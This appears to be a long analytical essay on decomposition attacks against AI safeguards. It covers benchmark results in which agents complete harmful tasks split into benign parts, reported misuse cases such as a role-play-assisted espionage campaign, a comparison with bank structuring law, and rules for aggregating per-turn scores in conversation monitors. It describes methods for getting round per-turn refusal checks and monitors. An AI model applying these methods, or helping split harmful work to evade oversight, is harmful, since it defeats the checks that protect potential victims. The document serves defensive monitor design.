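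A detector with an AUROC of 0.86 is still too inaccurate to ban users automatically, but an operator could use it to decide whose history to examine more closely. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 catches about 6% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with 0.86 catches about 21%. At that false-positive rate, if one user in a thousand is an attacker, only about 2% of the users the better detector flags would be attackers.

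Large volumes of ordinary traffic make the problem worse, because some harmless prompts get high scores and a long history contains more of them. Suppose 5% of harmless prompts and 50% of harmful parts score above 0.6. Among users with ten prompts, an honest user averages 0.5 prompts above that score, while an attacker who sent five harmful parts averages 2.75. Among users with 400 prompts, an honest user averages 20, and an attacker who sent eight harmful parts averages just under 24. That difference is no larger than the typical chance variation between honest users (about four prompts in either direction).

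Running a classifier on the stored prompts can work better than counting them, since it may detect that several belong to one project. But it has to pick those few out of 30 prompts that are mostly false positives, and some of the harmful parts may have scored too low to be stored. To keep catching such attackers, the operator has to lower the threshold and accept more false positives. Brown and colleagues found that diluting the harmful prompts in this way significantly raised the false-positive rate of every classifier they tried.

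The buffer also depends on knowing which prompts belong to the same person. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, earlier research showed that a monitor can block a split task if it correctly groups all of the task's requests. The monitor may overlook the attack if the group is missing some of those requests, and it may block an innocent person if the group includes other people's requests.

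### Split tasks given to software agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports newer measurements from DecompBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful work in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, a file store and a chat system. Nearly half of its 253 tasks involve tampering with audit records or committing financial crime. Carnegie Mellon University announced the benchmark in November 2026 in an article by Williams, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*.

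Kothamasu and colleagues designed each task to be harmful as a whole, to require several dependent steps, to consist of parts that are benign on their own, and to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards to complete. To check that the parts were benign, they showed all 1,522 of them, one at a time, to three safety classifiers, each of which labeled about 97% harmless. The parts that any one classifier flagged could belong to at most about a fifth of the tasks, so stopping an attack at the first flag would still have let at least about four-fifths of the tasks through.

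Each agent received every task both as a single request and as a series of parts (six on average). The researchers cleared the conversation history before each new part to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. The agent could still find whatever its earlier work had left in the company's files and databases. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed every check on the final result, such as whether a certain row had appeared in a database. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its parts.

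| Agent's model | Refused, whole task | Succeeded, whole task | Refused, in parts | Succeeded, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

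Splitting sharply reduced refusals for all seven models. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026, completed fewer split tasks than the smaller and older GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Progress in safety may account for some of this difference, but refusals can explain at most slightly more than half of it for the GPT models and about a third for the Claude models. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 20 points less often than GPT-5-mini and refused 11 points more often, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded 25 points less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and refused 8 points more often. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the newer models' failures to overthinking.

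Most failures on split tasks were mistakes the agent made while trying to do the work, such as sending a malformed command to a database. Refusals accounted for between 3% and 32% of failures, depending on the model. Agents that make fewer mistakes would complete more of these attacks, unless their developers also found a way to recognize the attacks.

Comparing whole and split tasks mixes two effects, because splitting a task can get past refusals and also tells the agent how to proceed. Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted most of the whole tasks, so its results allow a rough separation of the two. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it accepted and about 33% of the split ones. For this model, splitting seems to have helped with the work as well as with getting past refusals, although the tasks it accepted whole may differ from those it refused. Brown and colleagues found the opposite on questions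 that models answer without refusing, perhaps because a plan helps an agent more than it helps a model picking one of several answers.

The uplift implied by these results depends on what else the attacker could use. As a baseline, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, though it never refused, so by this measure the uplift from Claude Opus 5 is the full 42.7 points. This baseline is weak for 2026, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, which is far more capable, and an attacker who removed its refusals might not need to split tasks at all. The benchmark did not include such a version of GLM-5.3. If it performed well, the uplift from guarded models would be much smaller.

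The results are also weak evidence about harmful tasks in general, because Kothamasu and colleagues deliberately built tasks that divide cleanly. Three of the same models refused 7% to 24% of the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark made by spreading existing harmful tasks over several turns, compared with 2% to 6% in DecompBench. Some harmful tasks have a step that looks bad however an attacker words it, and neither benchmark measures how common those tasks are. DecompBench also included no ordinary office work, so it can't be used to estimate how many honest users a defense would block.

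### Splitting in real attacks

Attackers have split harmful tasks in practice. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" and passed them to Claude. The software also kept track of the overall plan and collected the results, much as the attacker does in Brown and colleagues' model. Anthropic estimates that Claude performed 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

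The case does not show how much the splitting contributed, because the attackers combined it with a false story and nobody ran the campaign with only one of the two. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, and many of the tasks may have looked legitimate only because of it.

In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic describes splitting the task as part of how the attackers jailbroke Claude. Under the stricter definition, that description is correct only if some of Claude's replies broke its rules when read alone. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell which replies did, or how much of the attack a better check on each turn would have stopped.

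Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pattern that no single request reveals. This is good evidence for monitoring activity over time. But Anthropic detected the campaign after it had begun, and someone who patiently asks six questions would not produce a similar signal.

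Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes more cases. In one, a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its work over many sessions so that none of them revealed its full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon. The case shows that splitting up a task can get some help past the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the help was enough to produce a working weapon.

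Another case involved a buyer for Russian government and defense customers who used Claude for price inquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic describes these requests as seeming "individually mundane". The buyer may not have split the work on purpose, since procurement consists largely of small, mundane tasks. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A per-turn gate that checked only a price inquiry would have missed this purpose, while a monitor with access to the buyer's other requests could have found it in the briefings.

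Both of Anthropic's reports describe only operations that Anthropic caught. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco's security group Talos in August 2026, instead uses logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. It describes splitting work across sessions and files as one of several effective methods. Unverified claims to own the target system were among the most common methods and often worked on their own. A company that only tried to detect split tasks would therefore leave attackers an easier method.

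The clearest example of splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human supervision. It assigned the work to more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the full objective, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. Talos considers this division the toolkit's core method of evasion. But dividing a large job among specialized agents is also ordinary software design, so the structure alone doesn't prove that the operators chose it to avoid refusals. Talos reports other signs that they built the toolkit with refusals in mind.

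The logs can't show how often splitting succeeds, because Talos presents selected cases and does not count failed attempts. They also come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and more careful attackers may behave differently. But they do record what some attackers did after a refusal. One gave up on a guarded model that kept objecting and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. The guarded model added little to what that attacker could do, and even a perfect monitor on it would not have prevented the harm.

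## The comparison with bank deposits split to avoid reporting

US banks must report large cash transactions, and some customers divide a large sum into smaller ones to avoid the report. The law requires banks to add up a customer's transactions whatever the reasons for them, and it also defines a criminal offence, structuring, that depends on the customer's reasons. Government auditors have examined how both work in practice, including how often officials took money from people with no known link to any other crime.

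### The cash report, the daily total and the offence

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial institutions to report large cash transactions. Congress left the amount to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system. The report identifies the person who handled the cash and the person it was for, and investigators can search for it later. A report is not an accusation, and Homeland Security officials told GAO that these reports largely reflect lawful activity.

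If a reporting rule applied to each transaction separately, a customer could easily avoid it by splitting a deposit. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, and in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add transactions together. The current rule, *Aggregation* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank combines transactions from all its US branches and totals cash in and cash out separately. Money deposited at night or over a weekend counts toward the next business day.

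If the bank reporting rule is described as a conversation monitor, its aggregation rule is a simple sum, its history is one business day and its threshold is $10,000. The total resets to zero each morning.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Under FinCEN's regulations, structuring can involve one transaction or many, in any amount, on one day or several, at one bank or several. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

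Banks also have to report their suspicions, under a power that Congress gave the Treasury in 1992. FinCEN and four banking regulators jointly issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which explains when this duty applies to structuring. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if one or more transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect an attempt to avoid a cash report. It normally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

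### Four deposits of $2,600 and four of $9,500

Two sets of deposits show how these rules divide the work.

| | Four deposits of $2,600 on Monday | Four deposits of $9,500, Monday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10,400 | $38,000 |
| Highest total for one business day | $10,400 | $9,500 |
| Must the bank file a cash report? | Yes, if it knows the deposits are for one person | No |
| Must it file a suspicious activity report? | Only with reason to suspect evasion or another crime | Only with reason to suspect evasion or another crime |
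| Has the customer committed structuring? | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |

A check on single deposits would pass each $2,600 deposit by a wide margin. A check on the daily total flags the fourth deposit, which raises the total from $7,800 to $10,400. The bank doesn't have to work out why the customer came in four times, because it files the same report for a florist who empties her till every two hours as for someone who hoped to avoid one.

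The four $9,500 deposits total $38,000, almost four times the $10,000 threshold, but produce no cash report because banks add up each day's deposits separately. If banks added up five business days instead and kept the threshold, they would catch these deposits, but they would also have to report every shop that deposits more than $2,000 in cash a day. If they raised the threshold to $50,000 to compensate, the $38,000 would again go unreported.

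Whether cash deposits made on different days count as structuring depends on the customer's purpose. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on multiple days. FinCEN wrote that banks do not add such deposits together for the cash report, but the customer is still structuring if the aim is to avoid that report.

Suppose one customer runs a restaurant and deposits about $9,500 in cash each day. Another has sold a boat for $38,000 and deposits a quarter of the money each day to avoid a report. The two sets of deposits are identical, like the questions from the stalker and the privacy officer. Only the boat seller has committed a crime, and it is a crime even if he owned the boat and paid all his taxes. The bank can often tell the two apart, though, because it knows which customer has a restaurant, a fact that isn't in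 the list of deposits.

In its October 2025 answers, FinCEN said that one or more transactions near $10,000 do not, on their own, require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect evasion. Several bank representatives told GAO about one such reason, which is that some customers who seem uncomfortable giving personal information cancel a large transaction or break it up. If a customer arrives with $12,000, hears about the form and then deposits $9,500, the bank has much more reason for suspicion than the amount alone would give it.

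The answers did not change the law, and banks may still use automated systems to look for patterns. But the answers should reduce the number of reports banks file merely to be safe. Under them, banks also don't have to open a separate review of a customer after filing a report, or document a decision not to file. FinCEN said it wanted to stop banks from spending resources on work that doesn't give investigators the information they need. The potential savings are large because, according to GAO, banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 through 2023.

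### Ratzlaf and the question of intent

If the case depends on purpose, a court has to decide how much the person must have known. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). According to Pomeroy-Murphy's summary of the case for law students, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino employee told him that the casino had to report cash dealings over $10,000 and that banks had the same duty. Ratzlaf then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each at banks in the area.

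Ratzlaf knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. The dispute was over whether the government also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Appeals courts had agreed that it did not, until one ruled otherwise in 1993, according to the Justice Department's *Structuring*, a prosecutors' manual. In January 1994, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf by a vote of 5–4. The penalty at the time applied to people "willfully violating" the law, and the Court read this to require proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful.

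Congress responded in September of the same year. It gave structuring its own penalty clause, which applies to whoever violates the section and does not contain the word "willfully". TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, lists what the government has to prove now:

1. The person engaged in acts of structuring.
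2. The person knew that the banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000.
3. The person intended to evade that requirement.

The deposits can establish only the first of these. The other two need evidence about the person, which Ratzlaf's conversation with the casino employee supplied. A chatbot's refusal can provide similar evidence. If an assistant has explained that it won't help identify a stranger, a user who then asks separately for that person's age, town and job has at least been told about the limit, while a user who was never refused may not know it exists.

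None of the three elements concerns harm. Ratzlaf was trying to pay a debt, and his money could have been legal. The structuring law makes evasion an offence because it deprives the government of a report, whether or not that report would have exposed anything. An AI provider has no such interest in its own threshold. Evasion matters to it only as a sign, possibly a misleading one, that a user might do harm.

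### Taking money on the strength of a pattern

It misled the investigators whose work TIGTA audited. US law allows the government to take property involved in structuring through a civil case, without convicting the owner of a crime. Agents need probable cause to seize the money, and to keep it, the government must show that structuring more likely than not occurred. From fiscal year 2012 through 2015, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized $130.6 million in assets this way in 649 investigations.

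TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the first three of those years. It dropped five that did not fit the audit's criteria and could not determine the source of the money in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was part of any illegal activity besides the alleged structuring. The investigators had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government took and kept $17.1 million.

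The 252 cases are mistakes by the standard of the seizure program, whose stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises. They are not necessarily mistakes in law, since a person can break the law by structuring legal money, and TIGTA thought that many of the patterns were compelling and might indicate tax avoidance. The 91% describes only the people the agents acted against. It is not a false-positive rate, which would be the share of all lawful depositors whose money the agents seized, and which must have been tiny given how many businesses deposit cash.

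The procedure made errors hard to catch. Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and withdrawals to justify a seizure, and usually asked the owner for an explanation only afterwards. In 43 of the 54 investigations where owners offered realistic explanations, TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered them. A shop whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises, for instance, would have an honest reason to keep each deposit just below that amount. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed too late.

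Money may also have influenced which cases the agencies chose. Local, state and federal agencies that worked on a case could ask for up to 80% of what the government kept, and by September 2015 they had received 44% of the forfeited money. Some prosecutors' offices promoted what TIGTA calls "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money early and negotiated a settlement. TIGTA does not show that this incentive caused the bad cases, but an agency that could receive part of the money has less reason to look for an innocent explanation.

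Both policies changed before the audit appeared. In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing structured money that came from legal sources unless the circumstances were exceptional, and the Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it fell to 22 in 2015. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners they could ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

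A later administration could have reversed these policies. In April 2017, members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to limit such seizures by law (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress enacted a version of it in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Structuring is still an offence, so a restaurant owner who splits lawful takings to avoid a report can still face prosecution, but the IRS can no longer seize the money on that basis alone.

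### How often investigators use the reports

Cash reports seldom lead to anything so drastic, and investigators never open most of them. Financial institutions filed more than 167 million between fiscal years 2014 and 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. For 2023 alone, GAO counted access through both the portal and those systems, and found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports.

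Access is an imperfect measure of use. One click can download thousands of reports that nobody reads, while an investigator can read part of a report on the search screen without leaving a record. Reports that named more than 50 people or businesses had an access rate of 52% in 2023, compared with 2.3% for all reports. GAO suggests this may be because a report with more names matches more searches.

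The agencies nonetheless value the reports. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% had used them in the previous three years, and 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. About 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation. These figures are consistent with the low access rate because police use the reports much as they use a telephone directory, which can be useful even though most entries go unread.

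Cash reports are less useful for revealing crimes that nobody suspects yet. IRS criminal investigators told GAO that about 35 of their cases a year began with one. According to CPA Practice Advisor's more recent *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, almost 89% of IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a filing of some kind connected with the main subject, but only 11.7% started from a filing. The 89% overstates what the filings contribute, because a cash business may have dozens of reports on file whether or not its owner is a criminal.

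Filing reports also costs money. Lawmakers wrote in a letter, described by the law firm Orrick (2026), that about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports were filed in 2025. GAO used FinCEN's estimates to calculate an average cost of $3.40 per cash report. At that rate, the 2025 cash reports would cost about $73 million. Some banks gave GAO figures between $10 and $81 per report, which would raise the total to between $215 million and $1.7 billion.

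### A threshold from 1972

One reason for the volume is that the threshold has not been adjusted for inflation. A threshold of about $72,880 in 2023 would have matched its 1972 value. GAO calculated that adjusting for inflation would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have reduced the 2023 total by 65%.

However, a higher threshold would also remove some useful reports. In 2023, agencies accessed 2.2% of the stored reports for amounts below $50,000 and 3.4% of those for amounts above it. The gap is small, so the amount of cash is a weak guide to whether an agency will access a report. About 76% of the agencies in GAO's survey thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime.

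The general reporting threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026, according to the eCFR. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in Congress, would raise it to $30,000. In July 2026, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that the Treasury's leadership was discussing the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). FinCEN's pending proposal to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programs would not change the thresholds. FinCEN (2026) says the proposal would let banks concentrate on higher-risk areas.

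FinCEN has instead lowered the reporting threshold in places it considers risky. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that ran from March to September 2026 and required certain money services businesses, such as those that transfer money, to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and verify the customer's identity. In *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, Blankenship (2026) reported in September that FinCEN was requiring such reports from businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. A $4,000 cash transaction can therefore trigger a report in one town but not in another.

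On November 9, 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a proposal to lower the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the existing $3,000 threshold stays.

### Dollars add, but risks may not

A deposit of $2,600 raises the day's total by $2,600 whatever else the customer has deposited. Risk in a conversation rarely adds up this way. The three trivia questions that together open the padlock carry no risk individually, so their risks sum to zero. A user who asks one mildly risky question five times in slightly different words learns no more than one answer would provide, but a sum would count the risk five times.

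Sometimes risk can be added up if it is measured in a different quantity. In the beekeeping example, the three traits divided the number of candidates by 10, 50 and 80. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are about 1.0, 1.7 and 1.9, and they add up to 4.6, the logarithm of 40,000, which is the number of adults in the town. A monitor could add up these logarithms much as a bank adds up dollars. This works only if the traits are unrelated. If the user already knows that the person teaches, learning that the person works at a school narrows the field very little, and adding the full value of both facts would exaggerate the danger.

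Even with dollars, banks find it difficult to decide which transactions belong together. The rule covers both the person who hands over the cash and the person it is for. GAO found that some banks record the identity of everybody who brings in cash, some start at low amounts such as $500, and three large banks do so only above $10,000. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and some investigators complained that large reports combine unrelated transactions. A chatbot provider faces a similar question when an assistant in an office answers requests from 30 employees through one account.

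### Who the customer is

Banks have a great advantage because they must verify their customers' identities. A chatbot account usually requires much less, so a provider that wants to link several accounts to one person has to rely on weaker evidence. A monitor could also copy a limit in the cash rule, which applies only when the bank knows that the transactions are by or for the same person, so a resemblance between two strangers is not enough.

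A bank's daily total also covers only deposits at that bank, although the structuring offence covers deposits split between several. Three arrangements help to detect deposits split between banks. FinCEN's database combines reports from all institutions. Under a program GAO describes, law enforcement can ask institutions, through FinCEN, to look for the accounts of people it suspects of terrorism or money laundering. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets banks voluntarily share information with each other about suspected money laundering. In June 2026, according to Baltimore Star's *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*, the Treasury introduced measures to let banks share customer information faster.

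That last change was part of the government's campaign on immigration. It illustrates how, once institutions can pool what they know about their customers, a government can use the system for purposes its designers did not intend. The danger would be greater with chatbots, since a person's conversations can reveal far more than a list of cash deposits.

### A public limit and a hidden score

The $10,000 threshold is public, which makes it easier to avoid. Officials from most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed stressed that criminals change their behavior to stay under it. Many of these officials saw a benefit in this, because trying to avoid a cash report can expose a criminal in other ways, for example by prompting a suspicious activity report. A well-known threshold also makes intent easier to prove. Homeland Security investigators told GAO that a higher threshold could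 make it harder to show that a suspect knew about it.

A chatbot's threshold is usually a score that the user never sees. Someone whose requests score 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7 has probably not aimed for that number, so a run of scores just below the threshold is much weaker evidence of intent than a run of $9,500 deposits. The exception is a user who has been testing the limit and can infer roughly where it is from the refusals.

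Hiding the score protects the provider against some attackers, but it also keeps honest users from knowing why a harmless question is suddenly refused. A provider could explain in general terms what it adds up, such as facts that narrow down a private person's identity, without publishing the numbers. Honest users would then understand the refusal, and anyone who carried on would find it harder to claim ignorance.

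### Reporting later and answering now

A bank can accept a deposit and report it weeks later. If the report is unnecessary, the bank has wasted a few dollars or some staff time and the customer has lost some privacy, but the money is in the account. A chatbot has to answer or refuse within seconds. If it refuses unnecessarily, the user doesn't get the answer, and if it answers when it should have refused, it may give an attacker what he wanted.

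Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. The IRS returned $43.7 million of the money it had seized in civil structuring cases between fiscal 2012 and 2015, but an assistant that has named the left-handed beekeeping teacher can't take the name back. However, a user who waits an hour while somebody reviews the conversation has usually lost only that hour, while a business may be unable to pay its staff after agents empty its account.

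This weakens the case for applying the TIGTA audit's lesson about strong evidence to everything a provider does. Agents needed strong evidence before a seizure because a mistaken one did great damage. A provider can reasonably withhold a single sensitive answer on weaker evidence, as long as it does not also close the account. Closing an account, or reporting its owner to the police, is much closer to a seizure and calls for a similar standard.

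Providers, like banks, can also review activity after it happens. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign this way, after it had begun. Such a review can let a provider block the next request and identify the customer, but the provider can't take back answers the customer already has.

### When splitting is itself a crime

The structuring law lets the government punish evasion without proving any underlying harm. Splitting up a request to a chatbot is not in itself a crime, although using the answers may be. A provider can forbid the practice in its terms of service, but it can do no more than close the account, and the user may be able to open another.

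Splitting is also weaker evidence of bad intent in a conversation than at a bank. A person with $38,000 in cash has little to gain from making four trips instead of one, so an unexplained series of trips looks odd. Chatbot users have good reason to work in steps, because each answer helps them think of the next question, and Kothamasu and colleagues' results suggest that splitting a long task can help an agent complete it. A provider that treated splitting as an offence would accuse a large share of its customers.

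A stronger sign is a change of behavior in response to the limit. A customer who takes back part of his cash after hearing about the form resembles a user who is refused and then requests the same information in pieces. This is not conclusive, because the customer may dislike giving out his address and the user may think the assistant misunderstood. But both have reacted to the rule, so the pattern is less likely to be accidental.

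### Lessons for a conversation monitor

The most useful part of the bank system is the way it matches consequences to evidence. A daily total above $10,000 leads only to a record, reason to suspect evasion leads to a report for investigators to consider, and punishment requires proof of knowledge and intent. The seizures went wrong when agents acted on evidence that justified only a closer look. A monitor could match its responses to the evidence in the same way. A rising total might send the conversation to a slower and more accurate model, a specific suspicion might lead the assistant to withhold one detail or ask a person to review the case, and only strong evidence would lead to the user losing the account.

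The $9,500 deposits show the weakness of relying on one fixed window. A patient person can spread the work over a longer period than the window covers, and lengthening the window brings in more harmless activity. Banks automatically add up deposits over a short window and use judgment to assess longer patterns. A provider could likewise add up scores within a session and review longer histories less often, using a method that considers how the requests relate to each other.

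Cash reports go unread when they arrive faster than anyone can examine them. The police can tolerate this because a report can stay in a database until its subject comes under investigation. A flag is much less useful to a provider that wants to prevent harm if nobody opens it until after the harm has happened. The provider should therefore judge a monitor by how many of its flags a reviewer reads in time and how many of those reveal a real problem, rather than by how many it generates.

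Finally, a threshold needs a date for its next review. In 1972 the reporting limit applied to unusually large sums, but because of inflation it now also covers the ordinary takings of gas stations and grocery stores. Conversation scores can drift faster than prices, because a provider may replace the classifier several times a year, and a 0.4 from the new version may not be equivalent to a 0.4 from the old one. As more people give chatbots long tasks, more harmless sessions will also reach any fixed total.

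## Rules for adding up the scores of single messages

A monitor that adds up the risk scores of single messages will flag long harmless conversations, and one that averages them can miss a user who persists. Researchers have proposed several rules that avoid both problems. How well these rules work depends mostly on whether the scores of single messages contain any sign of harm.

### Six rules on one conversation

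Suppose a session has six turns and the gate scores each one 0.3. The gate's threshold is 0.7, so it allows all six. The table shows the results of six aggregation rules for this session and for a harmless session of 20 turns that score 0.05 each.

| Rule | What it computes | Result after six turns | Acts at | Harmless session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The highest score so far | 0.30 | Never | No alarm |
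| Average | The sum divided by the number of turns | 0.30 | Never | No alarm |
| Plain sum | All scores added together | 1.80 | Turn 3 | False alarm at turn 14 |
| Fading sum | The latest score plus 80% of the previous total | 1.11 | Turn 3 | No alarm |
| Peak plus accumulation | The highest score plus extra for persistence | 0.75 | Turn 2 | No alarm |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | The evidence above the normal level, never less than zero | 12.6 | Turn 4 | No alarm |

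The first five rules act at 0.7. CUSUM uses a different scale, with an alarm level of 8 and a normal score of 0.05.

Taking the maximum gives the same verdict as the per-turn gate. A weighted average does no better, because it can never exceed the highest score. Let M be the highest of the scores s₁ to sₙ, and give each score a weight wᵢ that is zero or more, with at least one weight above zero. Since every sᵢ is at most M, the sum of wᵢsᵢ is at most M times the sum of the weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights shows that the weighted average is at most M. So if every turn scores below 0.7, the average is also below 0.7, regardless of how long the session lasts or how much weight the later turns receive.

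Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attack conversations. Five contained a suspicious phrase in every user message but averaged only 0.3 to 0.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would have allowed them.

The fading sum avoids the plain sum's false alarm because old scores lose weight over time. If every turn scores s and each total keeps a share d of the one before, the total levels off at s / (1 − d). With d = 0.8, the total levels off at 0.25 if every turn scores 0.05, and at 1.5 if every turn scores 0.3. With d = 0.5, turns that score 0.3 bring the total only to 0.6, which is too low for the rule ever to act. The choice of d therefore determines how high a steady score must be before the monitor responds.

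### An average with a lower threshold

Corll's proof shows only that a weighted average fails if it has to reach the threshold for single turns. An operator can set a lower threshold for the average, so Corll's conclusion that weighted averages are fundamentally unsuitable for scoring conversations is too strong.

Factories have long done this. An inspector who measures one part after another wants to notice when a machine has drifted, even if every part is still within limits. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, describes a fading average that combines each new reading x with the previous average z:

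new z = λx + (1 − λ)z

With λ = 0.2, the alarm limit settles at about one standard deviation from normal, while a check on single readings uses three. The limit can be tighter because an average fluctuates less than single readings do. The next table gives the average number of readings before an alarm for different amounts of machine drift.

| Drift, in standard deviations | Single readings | CUSUM | Fading average |
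|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The fading average and CUSUM perform almost equally well. Both detect small, lasting drifts about four times as fast as a check on single readings, but the single-reading check is slightly faster at detecting large jumps, so factories often run it alongside CUSUM. A provider can likewise keep its per-turn gate when it adds a monitor with memory.

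In the six-turn example, a fading average that starts at the normal level of 0.05 reaches 0.22 at the fifth turn, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag the session. But even the better methods take ten readings on average to detect a drift of one standard deviation, and many conversations end sooner.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll designed a rule for software that sits between an application and a language model and has to decide within microseconds, without calling a model of its own. The software searches each message for fixed text patterns in several categories, each with a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. For example, a claim that an administrator has authorized the request adds 0.3. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

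The conversation's score, also capped at 1, is the sum of five terms:

1. **Peak:** the highest score of any turn.
2. **Persistence:** the share of turns that match any pattern, multiplied by 0.45.
3. **Diversity:** 0.15 for each category beyond the first that appears anywhere in the conversation.
4. **Escalation:** 0.2 if the scores have risen at every step over at least the last three turns.
5. **Repetition:** 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages share more than half of their three-word sequences. Messages under 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) don't count.

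The software blocks the request if the total is at least 0.7. In the six-turn example, the peak is 0.3 and every turn matches, so persistence adds 0.45. If all the matches belong to one category and the other terms are zero, the total is 0.75 and the software blocks the session. Under a weighted average, the same session scores 0.3.

The repetition bonus equals the threshold, although Corll describes it as close to the threshold. According to the formula, a user who pastes in four similar drafts of a cover letter would be blocked even if none contained a suspicious phrase.

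The persistence term measures the share of turns that match rather than their number, so a longer attack doesn't score higher if the share is the same. Two matching turns out of two score 0.75, and so do 200 out of 200. A single matching turn would also score 0.75 if the software didn't wait for at least two user messages. Corll criticized the average for ignoring how long an attack lasts, but the new rule ignores it too.

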